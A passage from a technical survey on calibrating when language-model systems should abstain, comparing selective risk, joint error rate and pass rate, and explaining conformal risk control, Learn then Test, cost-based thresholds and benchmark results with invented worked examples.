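Şenol (2026), in *When Should LLMs Abstain?*, reports both rates for 11 models on 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. The method prompts a model to list the information it needs and rate its confidence in each item, and the model abstains if the average rating is below 0.9. Without abstention, both rates were 13.1%. With abstention, the joint error rate, which the paper calls the hallucination rate, fell to 8.9%, but the selective risk fell only to 10.3% because it is calculated over the 87.6% of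 questions the models still answered. The joint rate alone therefore overstates how much the answers improved.

Certified selective prediction bounds selective risk. Geifman and El-Yaniv gave such a guarantee for image classifiers, and *Learn then Test* (2021) controls selective risk with a procedure that later work on language models has adopted. Selective risk is also called the marginal false discovery rate, as *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) notes.

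Selective risk is harder to control because a stricter threshold can increase it. Suppose a system acts on ten proposals and the only wrong one has the highest consistency score. The selective risk is 10%. If the operator raises the threshold and the five lowest-scoring proposals drop out, one action in five is wrong and the selective risk rises to 20%. The joint error rate stays the same, since the system still takes one wrong action out of the same number of proposals. Raising the threshold can never increase the joint error rate or the pass rate of wrong proposals.

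This problem affects at least one published method. In *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) constructed an example where an earlier rule for choosing the threshold exceeds its target for selective risk, even though the calibration cases and the new case come independently from the same distribution. They also show that small errors matter more at low coverage. If the joint error rate is half a percentage point above the level the target allows, selective risk is half a point too high at full coverage and 5 points too high at 10% coverage.

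### Which rate to use

When software carries out actions unchecked, the joint error rate is the natural measure of the damage. Multiplying it by the number of proposals gives the expected number of wrong actions, 10 in case A and 30 in case B. If wrong actions each do about the same amount of harm, multiplying by that amount gives the expected loss. Gu and colleagues argue for this rate when a wrong answer does much more harm than an abstention, since a reviewer or a fallback can handle the withheld cases.

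The joint error rate has a weakness in security work because it rises when the model is wrong more often. An attacker who uses an unfamiliar method may suddenly triple the share of wrong proposals, and with it the joint error rate. The pass rate need not change, as long as the new wrong proposals have consistency scores like those of the old ones. An operator can therefore limit the pass rate to keep the joint error rate within a target even when the model does badly. To hold the joint error rate to 1% while up to 60% of proposals are wrong, the pass rate must be at most 0.01/0.6, or about 1.7%. For an automated system, I would state the target as a joint error rate and enforce it through a limit on the pass rate, although this would withhold more right proposals when the model is doing well.

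Selective risk may also suit automated systems. If software blocks users' accounts when it suspects an attack, the operator may find a joint error rate of 3% acceptable, but the blocked users will care more that 27% of the blocks are mistakes.

A person reading advice sees only the proposals the system has released, so they need the selective risk, which is how likely those proposals are to be wrong. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a patient whose diagnosis comes from a prediction the system accepted. If a doctor using the system in case B hears that "only 5% of wrong proposals get through", they could reasonably conclude that 95% of the advice is right, when the true figure is 73%.

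The other rates suit people who judge the system as a whole. Traub and colleagues compare methods by the joint error rate, averaged over many thresholds, because selective risk ignores the cases a system rejects. An auditor who wants to know what share of the model's mistakes the threshold catches needs the pass rate, which can be high even when selective risk is low.

A system can meet its target for selective risk and still let through a large share of its wrong answers. Wang, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Unanimously Wrong*, studied medical questions on which eight sampled answers agreed from the start, and found that 13.4% of these unanimous answers were wrong. Their system answered 55.3% of the questions with a selective risk of 9.0%, below its target of 15%. Multiplying 55.3% by 9.0% gives a joint error rate of about 5%. Dividing that by 13.4% gives a pass rate of about 37%, which is the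 share of wrong answers that got through.

Selective risk is an average, so it can mislead a reader with an unusual question. If a system gives 80 recommendations on routine questions with a 1% error rate and 20 on rare ones with a 30% error rate, its overall selective risk is 6.8%. That figure greatly overstates the risk for routine questions and understates it for rare ones. If the operator has enough labelled cases, it should report a separate figure for each kind of question.

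The choice of rate also affects how strict the threshold should be for advice. Hammar and colleagues suggest a higher tolerance for advice, which is reasonable if the reader catches most of the errors, but a looser threshold can make the advice less reliable. If the operator in case B loosened the threshold so that 20% of wrong proposals and 40% of right ones passed, the system would give 280 recommendations instead of 110, and 120 of the 280, or 43%, would be wrong.

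## Setting the threshold from labelled past cases

If an operator picks a threshold because errors seem rare enough on past cases, errors will often be more common on new cases, because the low rate was partly luck. Three procedures account for this. Each uses a calibration set, which is a set of past cases that people have labelled as right or wrong, to choose a threshold with a proven limit on one of the three error rates.

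An invented example illustrates all three. A system has answered 500 questions. For each one, it took the model's greedy answer as its proposal, drew ten more samples and counted how many matched it, giving a consistency score from 0 to 10. Of the proposals, 400 were right and 100 were wrong. The table shows what would have happened at five thresholds if the system had acted only on proposals that scored above the threshold.

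| Threshold | Answers given | Wrong answers given | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 400 | 38 | 9.5% |
| 6 | 350 | 24 | 6.9% |
| 7 | 290 | 14 | 4.8% |
| 8 | 210 | 8 | 3.8% |
| 9 | 100 | 4 | 4.0% |

### Ranking the wrong proposals

To limit the pass rate of wrong proposals to κ, Hammar and colleagues collect n cases in which the proposal was wrong and sort their scores from lowest to highest. The threshold is the score in position

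> ⌈(n + 1)(1 − κ)⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up. With 100 wrong proposals and a limit of 5%, 101 × 0.95 is 95.95, so the threshold is the 96th score. In the example that score is 9. The system then acts only when all ten samples match its proposal, which happens on 100 of the 500 questions.

The proof depends on ranking a new wrong proposal's score among the 100 old ones. If the new case is statistically like the old ones, its score is equally likely to take any of the 101 places. To pass, it must be higher than the 96th old score, which puts it in one of the top five places. The probability of that is 5/101, or 4.95%. Ties can only lower the probability, because a score equal to the threshold does not pass. The proof uses only the order of the scores, so it works for any consistency score.

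With 19 wrong proposals and a limit of 5%, the threshold is the highest of the 19 scores. With 18, the formula would use the 19th score, which doesn't exist, so the threshold is infinite and the system always abstains. A limit of 1% needs at least 99 wrong proposals. Finding them takes more labelling when the model is more accurate. People have to label about 500 cases to find 100 errors if the model is wrong on 20% of questions, and about 5,000 if it is wrong on 2%.

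Hammar and colleagues used 100 wrong proposals and set their threshold at 0.9. That meets the 5% limit if at least 96 of the 100 scores were 0.9 or lower, since an operator can safely round a threshold up but not down. When scores have few possible values, the threshold can end up too high to use. If five or more of the 100 wrong proposals had scored the maximum of 1, the threshold would also have been 1 and the system would never have acted.

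### Counting the wrong answers

A method called conformal risk control limits the joint error rate. It belongs to a family of methods, begun by Vladimir Vovk and collaborators in the late 1990s, that draw conclusions about a new case by treating it as one more member of the calibration set. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, extended these methods to any loss that never increases as the system becomes more cautious. For abstention, the operator chooses the smallest threshold at which

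> (wrong answers given) + 1 ≤ α(n + 1)

Here n is the number of labelled cases, both right and wrong, and α is the limit. With 500 cases and a limit of 5%, the right-hand side is 25.05, so the system may give at most 24 wrong answers on the calibration set. In the example, the threshold is 6 and the system answers 70% of the questions.

The added 1 stands for the new case. To see why it is enough, imagine someone who knows whether the new proposal is right. This person could choose the smallest threshold at which the system gives at most 25 wrong answers on all 501 cases. Since the order of the cases carries no information, the new case is equally likely to be any of the 501, so the probability that the system answers it wrongly is at most 25/501. The operator doesn't know the new label and so assumes the system will answer wrongly. The operator's threshold is therefore at least as strict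 as the informed person's, and since a stricter threshold never adds wrong answers, the same limit holds.

This safety margin is small, since without it an operator would allow 25 wrong answers instead of 24. Angelopoulos and colleagues also show that, if scores vary continuously, the expected error rate is at most 2/(n + 1) below the limit. In the example, the expected rate would be at least 4.6%, provided the model is wrong often enough for the limit to matter. Applied to the 100 wrong proposals alone, their rule requires that the number that pass, plus one, not exceed 5.05. At most four may therefore pass, which gives the same threshold as ranking.

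Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues tested conformal risk control on Gemini Pro, using limits of 5% and 10% for 4,000 questions from Temporal Sequences and limits of 10% and 20% for 1,000 from TriviaQA. They kept a fifth of the questions for testing and calibrated on random samples of various sizes from the rest. On Temporal Sequences, with a limit of 10% and 3,200 calibration questions, the model answered 6.5% of the test questions wrongly and abstained on 11.2% when the match count was the score. When the score was the log-probability of the greedy answer, these figures were 8.4% and 21.9%. With the match count and only 15 calibration questions, the model abstained on 58%.

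This was a fairly easy test. The highest error rate they report for any method at that limit is 12.3%, so the model was probably right on about 88% of the questions before any abstention. The results also come from a 2023 model, and they show that the procedure works but not how often a current model would abstain.

### Testing each threshold

Selective risk can rise with the threshold, as it does in the example between 8 and 9. Conformal risk control relies on a loss that never rises with the threshold. Angelopoulos and colleagues construct cases where the loss can rise and the true error rate is almost as high as possible, whatever the limit.

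*Learn then Test* avoids the problem by testing each candidate threshold separately. The hypothesis under test is that the selective risk at that threshold is above the limit α. If the system gives m answers on the calibration set and E of them are wrong, the p-value is

> P(Bin(m, α) ≤ E)

The operator calculates the probability of E or fewer errors in m answers if each answer is wrong with probability α. If this probability is small enough, the operator rejects the hypothesis that the error rate is at least α and accepts the threshold. With 100 answers and a limit of 10%, the probability of four or fewer errors is 2.4% and that of five or fewer is 5.8%. A single test at the 5% level therefore accepts the threshold only if there are at most four errors.

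If an operator tries ten thresholds and each unsafe one has a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one unsafe threshold passes could be as high as 50%. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of thresholds, so each of the ten must pass at the 0.5% level. With 100 answers, the probability of two or fewer errors is 0.2% and that of three or fewer is 0.8%, so a threshold passes with at most two errors. The chance of accepting any unsafe threshold is then at most 5%, so the operator can have 95% confidence that every accepted threshold meets the limit, and can use whichever gives the most answers.

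The example has ten candidate thresholds, from 0 to 9. The strictest, 9, gives four errors in 100 answers. This is a lower error rate than at 7, but 9 fails because 100 answers are too few to show that it is safe. Thresholds 8 and 7 pass. At 7, there are 14 errors in 290 answers, and the probability of 14 or fewer would be only 0.1% if the selective risk were 10%. Threshold 6 fails with a p-value of 2.6%, and the lower ones fail too. The system therefore uses 7 and answers 58% of the questions.

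*Learn then Test* also describes a way to avoid dividing the 5%. The operator fixes an order, usually starting with the strictest threshold, tests each threshold at the full 5% level and stops at the first failure. To accept any unsafe threshold, the procedure must first accept the earliest unsafe one in the order, and the chance of that is at most 5%. In the example, this method accepts 9, 8, 7 and 6 before it stops, so the system can answer 350 questions instead of 290. But one more error among the 100 highest-scoring questions would have stopped it at the first step, and the system would have answered no questions. Because of this risk, Wang and colleagues chose the Bonferroni correction for their study of unanimous medical answers, with 20 thresholds for each group of questions.

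The correction has to cover every threshold the operator tried. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* proves its guarantee for a list of thresholds fixed in advance, with a correction for the length of the list. Its algorithm, however, tries every score that occurs in the calibration set and makes no correction, so anyone who follows it as printed loses the proven guarantee. Wang and colleagues prove that thresholds taken from the calibration scores are still valid if the operator corrects for their number and counts only the answers strictly above each one.

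In *When the Model Shouldn't Cite*, Rushdi, Khan and Akengin apply the same kind of test to quotations from the Qur'an and the Hadith, which language models sometimes get wrong. They combine seven outputs from different models and abstain when too many disagree with the majority. They set the threshold using an exact binomial bound on selective risk, corrected for the number of thresholds. On the development set, the system abstained on 44% of the passages and was right on 94% of the rest.

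Not every claimed guarantee on selective risk holds up. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models*, derive one from Bayes' rule:

> P(right given that it acts) = P(acts given that it is right) × P(right) / P(acts)

They bound the two probabilities of acting by ranking scores, but for the probability that a proposal is right, they use the share of right proposals in the calibration set. That share varies by chance. A model that is right 80% of the time could easily get 76 or 84 questions right in a set of 100. The result is a reasonable estimate, but it isn't a guarantee because it doesn't allow for this variation.

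### Average and high-probability guarantees

Ranking and conformal risk control give guarantees that hold on average. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024), a textbook, explains that the average is over both the new case and the random choice of calibration cases. An operator usually has only one calibration set, and the threshold it gives may have a true error rate above the limit. If scores vary continuously and cases are independent, about 44% of calibration sets with 100 wrong proposals give a true pass rate above the 5% limit, and 2.4% give one above 10%. With 500 cases and conformal risk control, about 47% give a true joint error rate above 5%, but only about 3% give one above 7%.

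*Learn then Test* guarantees that, for at least 95% of calibration sets, the true error rate at the chosen threshold is within the limit. The binomial test can give the same guarantee for the other two rates. Because these rates never rise as the threshold rises, the operator can start from the strictest threshold and stop at the first failure, with no correction for the number of thresholds. The table shows how much stricter the 95% guarantee is for a limit of 5%.

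| | Pass rate, 100 wrong proposals | Joint error rate, 500 cases |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers allowed, average guarantee | 4 | 24 |
| Wrong answers allowed, 95% guarantee | 1 | 16 |
| Coverage in the example, average guarantee | 20% | 70% |
| Coverage in the example, 95% guarantee | 0% | 58% |

The smallest usable calibration set also grows, from 19 cases to 59. For the pass rate, all 59 have to be wrong proposals.

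Cruder ways of getting a high-probability guarantee are much more conservative. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues discuss one that uses Hoeffding's inequality, which applies to any loss between 0 and 1. With 500 cases and 95% confidence, it adds about 5.5 percentage points to the measured error rate, so it could not confirm a limit of 5% even if the system made no errors.

Some of their measured results for high-probability methods are hard to reconcile with the theory. With ten calibration questions and a limit of 10%, no correct method can give a 95% guarantee, since that takes at least 29 answers without an error. The system should have abstained on every question, yet one method gave wrong answers on about 12% of the test questions. Another gave wrong answers on an average of 11% or more, even with 300 calibration questions. The software seems more likely to be at fault than the theorems,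 and an operator should check that the system abstains when no threshold qualifies.

An average guarantee is enough if the operator recalibrates often with fresh cases, because lucky and unlucky sets of cases then average out. If one threshold applies to thousands of automated actions, the high-probability guarantee is worth its drawbacks.

An average guarantee for selective risk has come only recently. Angelopoulos (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, analyses the simple rule of choosing the lowest threshold at which the selective risk on the calibration set is within the limit. For limits below 50%, the true risk can exceed α on average by at most

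> 2(1 − α) E[K] / (n + 1)

K is the largest number of places the threshold moves in the ranking when one case is left out. If α is 10%, n is 500 and K averages 3, the excess is at most 1.1 percentage points. K tends to be small when the score ranks right answers well above wrong ones. It can be large when the selective risk stays close to α over a wide range of thresholds, because a single case can then move the threshold a long way. Angelopoulos suggests estimating the average of K by resampling the calibration set, so in practice the guarantee depends on an estimate.

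*Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) shows that average guarantees remain possible for rates that can rise with the threshold, if the calibration set is large compared with the number of thresholds. *A uniform improvement to conformal risk control via a generalization of e-closure* (2026) improves any valid rule of this type, assuming only exchangeability.

### What the guarantees assume

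All three procedures assume that new cases are statistically like the calibration cases. Ranking and conformal risk control need only exchangeability, while the binomial test needs independent cases from a single distribution. If attackers change their methods, a new wrong proposal may no longer be equally likely to take each place in the ranking, and the limit can fail (a later section covers such changes). Related cases are also a problem. If 500 labelled steps come from only 25 incidents, they carry less information about the next incident than 500 unrelated cases would, because steps from the same incident resemble each other.

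The labels also have to be accurate, and mistakes do the most damage where the samples agree. Suppose the example had 110 wrong proposals, but the people labelling them missed ten because all the samples matched and the answers looked convincing. The operator would think 4 of 100 wrong proposals pass at a threshold of 9, when 14 of 110 (13%) actually do. Labelling right proposals as wrong is usually less dangerous. Right proposals tend to have higher scores, so these mistakes raise the threshold and make the system abstain more.

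Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues allowed for labelling errors by calibrating the labelling test as well. On Temporal Sequences, they counted a similarity rating of 7 or more out of 10 as a match. This test made four mistakes in 100 responses. Adding one to both counts for the next case gives 5/101, so they set the allowance at 5 percentage points. On TriviaQA, the test made no mistakes, so the allowance was 1/101, or about 1 point. An operator would have to subtract the allowance from the limit before calibrating the threshold.

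Finally, the operator has to fix the score before looking at the calibration labels. If someone tries several prompts, temperatures and matching tests on the 500 cases and keeps whichever combination allows the most answers, its result will be partly due to luck that the proofs don't cover. Using separate cases for each step avoids this, but makes each set smaller. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* trains its scores and chooses its thresholds on one set of questions, freezes them, and tests them on another. It limits two kinds of error at once, each with a 5% chance of failure, so both limits hold together with 90% confidence.

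### A valid limit with a poor score

The proofs do not require the score to separate right proposals from wrong ones. Suppose the system in the example replaced its match count with a random number. Ranking would let through about 4 of the 100 wrong proposals and about 16 of the 400 right ones. Conformal risk control would let through 24 wrong proposals and about 96 right ones. Both limits hold, but in each case 20% of the answers are wrong, the same as if the system never abstained. *Learn then Test* with a limit of 10% would almost always find no acceptable threshold.

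Real scores can fail in the same way. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* tried to limit wrong answers with a score designed to detect whether a question could be answered. The upper bounds on the error rate were 56% and 61% for models with 2 to 3 billion parameters, and ranged from 31% to 47% for models with 7 to 14 billion. That score therefore could not support a limit below 31% for any of the models. The score measured something real, but answers to answerable questions mostly had similar scores whether they were right or wrong.

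A score can rank errors well without certifying the error rate of the answers it selects, as *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* points out. In the medical study, calibrating on all the questions together with a simple quantile rule gave a selective risk of 15.7% against a target of 10%. *Learn then Test* accepted no threshold for any target from 5% to 20%. The researchers obtained usable thresholds only by calibrating unanimous and contested questions separately, an approach that *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) develops for groups more generally. Finding no threshold still shows the operator that the score or the calibration set is too weak for the target, whereas the simple rule would have put an unsafe threshold into use.

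## The trade-off between abstaining and being wrong

After choosing which error rate to limit, an operator has to decide how low to set the limit. A stricter limit means fewer wrong actions and more abstentions. The number of additional abstentions depends on the model, the task and the consistency score.

### Risk–coverage curves

A risk–coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage for every threshold a system could use. To draw one, the operator sorts labelled cases by consistency score, works down from the highest, and records two values at each score: the share of all cases covered so far (coverage) and the share of those covered cases that are wrong (selective risk).

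In the previous section's invented example, the model was wrong on 100 of 500 questions, so the selective risk at full coverage is 20%. It falls to 9.5% at 80% coverage, 4.8% at 58% and 3.8% at 42%, then rises slightly to 4.0% at 20%. The curve ends there because the last 100 proposals all have the top score, and no threshold can separate them.

A random score would give a flat line at 20%. A perfect score would rank every right proposal above every wrong one, so the risk would stay at zero up to 80% coverage and then climb to 20% at full coverage. Real curves usually lie between the two. Researchers often summarize a curve by the area between it and the perfect one, and a smaller area is better.

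Summaries such as AUROC can hide the part of the risk-coverage curve that matters most. In *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026) tested small open models on trivia and medical questions. For Ministral 8B on BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions, semantic entropy had the highest AUROC of seven scores, 0.81. Yet with the entropy scores, the selective risk fell below 15% only when the system answered hardly any questions. Combining entropy with a probe, a small classifier that predicts from the model's internal activations whether its answer will be right, lowered the curve. But the low-coverage end of such a curve is very uncertain, because each test set had only about 150 questions. At 10% coverage, the system answers only 15 of them, and one more error raises the risk by 7 percentage points.

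### When a higher threshold helps

Abstaining improves accuracy only where right proposals pass more often than wrong ones, a condition that Gu and colleagues call separability. Their theorem also gives the size of the gain. As before, let w be the share of proposals that are wrong, p the pass rate of wrong proposals, q the pass rate of right ones, and C the coverage. Then

> gain in accuracy = w(1 − w)(q − p)/C

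The accuracy of the released answers is (1 − w)q/C, and without abstention it is 1 − w, so the difference is (1 − w)(q − C)/C. Since C = wp + (1 − w)q, the term q − C equals w(q − p), which gives the formula.

Suppose a model answers 80% of questions correctly, and 90% of its right answers and 40% of its wrong ones pass the agreement check. Out of 100 questions, the system releases 72 right answers and 8 wrong ones and abstains on the other 20. Accuracy on the questions it answers rises from 80% to 90%, and the joint error rate falls from 20% to 8%. The formula gives the same 10-point gain in accuracy, since 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.5/0.8 = 0.1. The system withholds 8 right answers to avoid 12 wrong ones, or two right answers for every three errors avoided.

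The same quantities show what a better score is worth when the joint error rate J is fixed:

> C = J/w + (1 − w)(q − p)

In the example, a model using a random score could answer 40% of the questions (0.08/0.2) with a joint error rate of 8%. The 50-point gap between the two pass rates adds another 40 percentage points (0.8 × 0.5).

The gain also depends on the model's original error rate. With the same pass rates, the gain peaks at 20 points when the model is wrong on 60% of questions, and is only 2.7 points when the model is wrong on 5%. The smaller gain is still useful because it cuts the selective risk by more than half, from 5% to 2.3%.

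Separability compares a threshold with no abstention, so it does not guarantee that raising the threshold further will help. The table breaks down the 500 invented proposals by score.

| Matching samples out of 10 | Proposals | Wrong | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 4 | 4.0% |
| 9 | 110 | 4 | 3.6% |
| 8 | 80 | 6 | 7.5% |
| 7 | 60 | 10 | 17% |
| 6 | 50 | 14 | 28% |
| 0 to 5 | 100 | 62 | 62% |

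At a threshold of 9, 24% of right proposals and 4% of wrong ones pass, so the condition holds easily. But raising the threshold from 8 to 9 increases the selective risk, because 3.6% of the 110 proposals it removes are wrong, compared with 3.8% of all those that passed at 8. For accuracy never to fall as the threshold rises, Gu and colleagues require the stronger condition that wrong proposals drop out at a higher rate than right ones at every step.

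### Voting and abstaining in *Pause and Reflect*

Gu and colleagues tested their method on four benchmarks: GSM8K, the competition problems of MATH, the hardest MATH problems as a separate set, and HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from several passages. They paired these with four open models of up to 8 billion parameters, in ten combinations. In each combination, the model wrote 16 reasoned responses to each of 1,300 questions. They used 200 questions to set the threshold by conformal risk control and the other 1,100 to test it, and averaged the results over 20 random splits.

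They also weighted the votes using a separate reward model trained to rate answers. A response with score r counted as exp(r) votes, so each extra point multiplied its weight by about 2.7, and a few highly rated responses could outvote a majority. The consistency score was the winning answer's share of the total weight.

On GSM8K, a 1.5-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 was right on 62% of problems with greedy decoding and 82.3% with a majority vote. Weighting the votes raised this to 87.4%. Adding abstention, with the joint error rate limited to 10%, gave the 90.1% reported earlier.

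By that count, weighting contributed 5.1 points of the improvement over majority voting and abstention contributed 2.7. The split is different if abstention is added first. Abstention with unweighted votes raised accuracy from 82.3% to 89.6%, but the system withheld 16% of its answers. Adding the weights then raised accuracy by only half a point but cut the abstention rate to 5%. Once the system could abstain, weighting mainly allowed it to answer more questions.

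The table shows results with weighted votes for four of the combinations.

| Questions and model | Accuracy, no abstention | Accuracy, 10% limit | Coverage, 10% limit | Accuracy, 5% limit | Coverage, 5% limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, DeepSeek-R1 1.5B | 87% | 90% | 95% | 95% | 80% |
| MATH, Qwen3 1.7B | 72% | 87% | 75% | 92% | 63% |
| Hardest MATH, Qwen3 8B | 53% | 83% | 55% | 90% | 45% |
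| HotpotQA, Qwen3 8B | 70% | 82% | 53% | 83% | 13% |

The second and fourth rows start from similar accuracy, but with a 5% limit the system answers 63% of the MATH problems and only 13% of the HotpotQA questions. On HotpotQA, right and wrong answers had similar scores, so cutting coverage from 53% to 13% improved accuracy by less than two points.

On MATH, much of the disagreement came from responses that were cut off at the 4,096-token limit. If a response had not reached an answer by then, the software usually took the last number in it as the answer. With Qwen3 1.7B, 69% of the responses to withheld questions were cut off, compared with 27% of all responses. In one example, 15 of the 16 responses were cut off, and the only one that finished had the right answer. A higher token limit might have led to correct answers on more of these questions than a better threshold could.

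Faulty grading also affected some results. The software sometimes left a formatting tag in answers from the Qwen3 models, so some correct answers did not match the reference. Removing the tag raised Qwen3 1.7B's majority-vote accuracy on GSM8K from 73% to 91%. The DeepSeek results barely changed.

For 35 of the 1,300 MATH problems in a further test, Qwen3 14B gave the same answer in all 16 responses, and the grader marked it wrong. A threshold can remove these cases only by withholding every answer. Average coverage was 96% with a 10% limit on wrong answers, 77% with a 5% limit and 6% with a 2% limit. At least 24 of the 35 answers were correct but written in a form the grader rejected, such as −1/4 instead of −0.25.

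### Computer code and religious quotations

Two programs can do the same thing with almost no code in common, so comparing their text is a poor way to tell whether they agree. In *Task Abstention for Large Language Models in Code Generation*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) compared programs by running them. For each task, a model wrote 64 programs and 64 test cases. The system grouped programs that gave the same output on every test, and one version used the fraction of programs in the largest group as the consistency score.

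The researchers wanted to decline tasks that the model probably could not do. They counted an abstention as justified if the probability that three randomly chosen programs would all fail was above 20%, which happens when fewer than about 41.5% of the model's programs are right. They set the threshold with *Learn then Test*. Their proof limits the average risk over all tasks, with abstentions counted as zero, although they describe it as a limit for each task.

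On MBPP, a set of basic Python problems, Qwen2.5-Coder 32B could stay within the limit by abstaining on about 30% of tasks. With perplexity as the score, which measures how improbable the model's own text is under the model, it had to abstain on more than 80%. Even with the better score and a filter for bad tests, only 49% of its abstentions on MBPP were justified, so it could probably have done about half of the tasks it abstained on.

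Zhou and colleagues needed the filter because some tests were invalid. If the task is to compute the nth Fibonacci number and a test sets n to −1, one correct program may report an error while another returns 0, so the two seem to disagree. The filter removed tests that made many programs crash or produced widely varying outputs. On HumanEval, another set of Python problems, this raised the share of justified abstentions for Qwen2.5-Coder from 44% to 73%.

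On quotations from the Qur'an and the Hadith, Rushdi and colleagues' system had to abstain on 14% of passages for its accuracy to exceed the reference score from a competition that did not allow abstention. The comparison is rough because the competition used different passages. The 94% accuracy at 44% abstention reported earlier corresponds to a joint error rate of about 3.4%. Abstaining this often may be acceptable for quotations, which people can usually check by hand quickly, but a programmer might not find a system useful if it handed back half of all tasks.

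### Weighing errors against referrals

The operator can use Chow's rule to choose a point on the curve. If a wrong action costs L, abstaining costs a and a right action costs nothing, then acting on a proposal that is wrong with probability e is cheaper when eL is less than a, or

> e < a/L

If an error is twenty times as bad as a referral to an expert, the system should act only when the chance of error is below 5%. The harm of a referral should include the expert's own mistakes. If the expert is wrong 2% of the time, that harm rises from 1 to 1 + 0.02 × 20 = 1.4, and the limit rises to 7%.

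The losses from errors and abstentions must be measured from the same baseline. *Answer or Abstain* (2026) relates Chow's rule to scoring rules that penalise wrong answers, like those in the earlier tests of stated confidence. Under such a rule, abstaining gives up the point for a right answer, so a penalty of 19 makes an error 20 points worse than a right answer and as bad as 20 abstentions. Confusing the penalty with the total loss from an error matters most when the penalty is small. With a penalty of 1, a model should abstain if it is less than 50% sure, but if the total loss from an error equals the loss from one abstention, it should never abstain.

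The rule also needs the actual probability that a proposal is right, and a consistency score doesn't provide it. In the invented example, proposals that matched nine of the ten samples were right 96% of the time, not 90%. For this reason, *Trajectory-Derived Confidence for Reliable, Resource-Aware Clinical Text-to-SQL Agents* (2026) calibrates its estimates before applying the rule to software that queries clinical databases. The next table avoids the problem by adding up the costs directly for the 500 invented questions, counting each referral as 1.

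| Threshold | Total cost if an error costs 10 | Total cost if an error costs 20 |
|---|---|---|
| No abstention | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| 5 | 480 | 860 |
| 6 | 390 | 630 |
| 7 | 350 | 490 |
| 8 | 370 | 450 |
| 9 | 440 | 480 |
| Always abstain | 500 | 500 |

When an error costs 20, the best threshold is 8. The cost rule's 5% limit applies to each proposal, not to the average, and proposals with exactly eight matches are wrong 7.5% of the time. An operator who applied the limit to selective risk would have chosen 7, where that risk is 4.8%. Even the best threshold costs only 10% less than sending every question to an expert, and that saving also has to cover the cost of the system.

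The estimates behind such a choice are rough. Four errors in 110 proposals could easily come from a true error rate between 1% and 9%, so the case for a threshold of 8 rather than 9 is weak. Stated costs are also uncommon. *Cost-Aware Abstention for LLM-Based IT Ticket Classification* (2026) reports that studies of software for routing support requests rarely use an explicit cost model or allow abstention.

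### When waiting does harm

Suppose a model proposes to disconnect a server because it seems to have ransomware. Disconnecting a healthy server costs 20 and asking an expert costs 1, but if the server is infected, the ransomware does another 9 units of damage before the expert replies. Adding that damage to the cost of abstaining would give a limit of 10/20, or 50%. That is too high, because waiting does no harm if the server is healthy. The average cost of waiting is 1 + 9(1 − e), and acting is cheaper when

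> e < (a + D)/(L + D)

where D is the damage that a delay does if the proposal is right. Here the limit is 10/29, or 34%. The system should disconnect the server if it is at least 66% sure of the infection, whereas without the continuing damage it would have to be 95% sure. As D grows, the limit approaches 100%, and the system should act on almost any suspicion.

The formula assumes that a wrong proposal means there was no threat. If the network is infected but the model has picked the wrong server, the damage continues whether the system acts or waits. Acting may make things worse if people believe they have dealt with the problem.

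Later in the same recovery, once the server is offline, waiting an hour before wiping its disk does little harm, while wiping it too early destroys evidence permanently. If that mistake is as bad as 200 referrals, the limit is 0.5%. One threshold for every step, such as the 0.9 that Hammar and colleagues used, will be either too strict for disconnecting the server, which leads to unnecessary requests for feedback, or too loose for wiping it. An operator could instead set a threshold for each type of action, although each would need its own calibration cases.

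### How many samples to draw

*Cascaded Language Models for Cost-effective Human-AI Decision-Making* (2025) estimates the computing cost of a response as

> s × (t_in + ρ × t_out)

Here s is the number of parameters in the model, t_in and t_out are the numbers of input and output tokens, and ρ is the computation needed per output token relative to an input token. By this estimate, ten samples take as much computation as one response of the same length from a model ten times as large. The delay can be much shorter than the total computing time because the samples can run in parallel.

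Gu and colleagues varied the number of samples for Qwen3 1.7B on GSM8K, with a 10% limit on the joint error rate. The last column below, calculated from their figures, shows how many extra samples the system drew for each additional question it answered.

| Samples per question | Coverage | Accuracy | Extra samples per additional answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 64.9% | 85.3% | |
| 8 | 72.7% | 86.2% | 51 |
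| 12 | 77.0% | 87.4% | 93 |
| 16 | 79.7% | 87.4% | 148 |
| 20 | 80.7% | 87.6% | 400 |

Accuracy hardly changes after 12 samples, and most of the benefit is in coverage. If a sample costs one cent, going from 16 to 20 costs $4 for each additional answer, which may still be less than an expert would charge. These figures are rough, because coverage varied by several points between random splits and the grading fault affected this combination most.

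Small samples also leave few possible thresholds when each vote counts equally, so the system may have to abstain more than its error limit requires. For the DeepSeek model on GSM8K, the system answered 63% of problems with four unweighted votes and 81% with four weighted ones. The unweighted system's joint error rate was 5.9%, well below the 10% limit. Rating the responses adds little computation. For the hardest MATH problems, Qwen3 8B took about 122 hours on one processor to write the responses, and the reward model took about one hour to rate them.

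Sampling more programs cannot make up for using a poor score to decide when to abstain. Zhou and colleagues let the perplexity method use 256 programs per task, while their own method ran 64 and compared the outputs. For DeepSeek-Coder on HumanEval, 37% of the perplexity method's abstentions were justified, compared with 72% for their own method.

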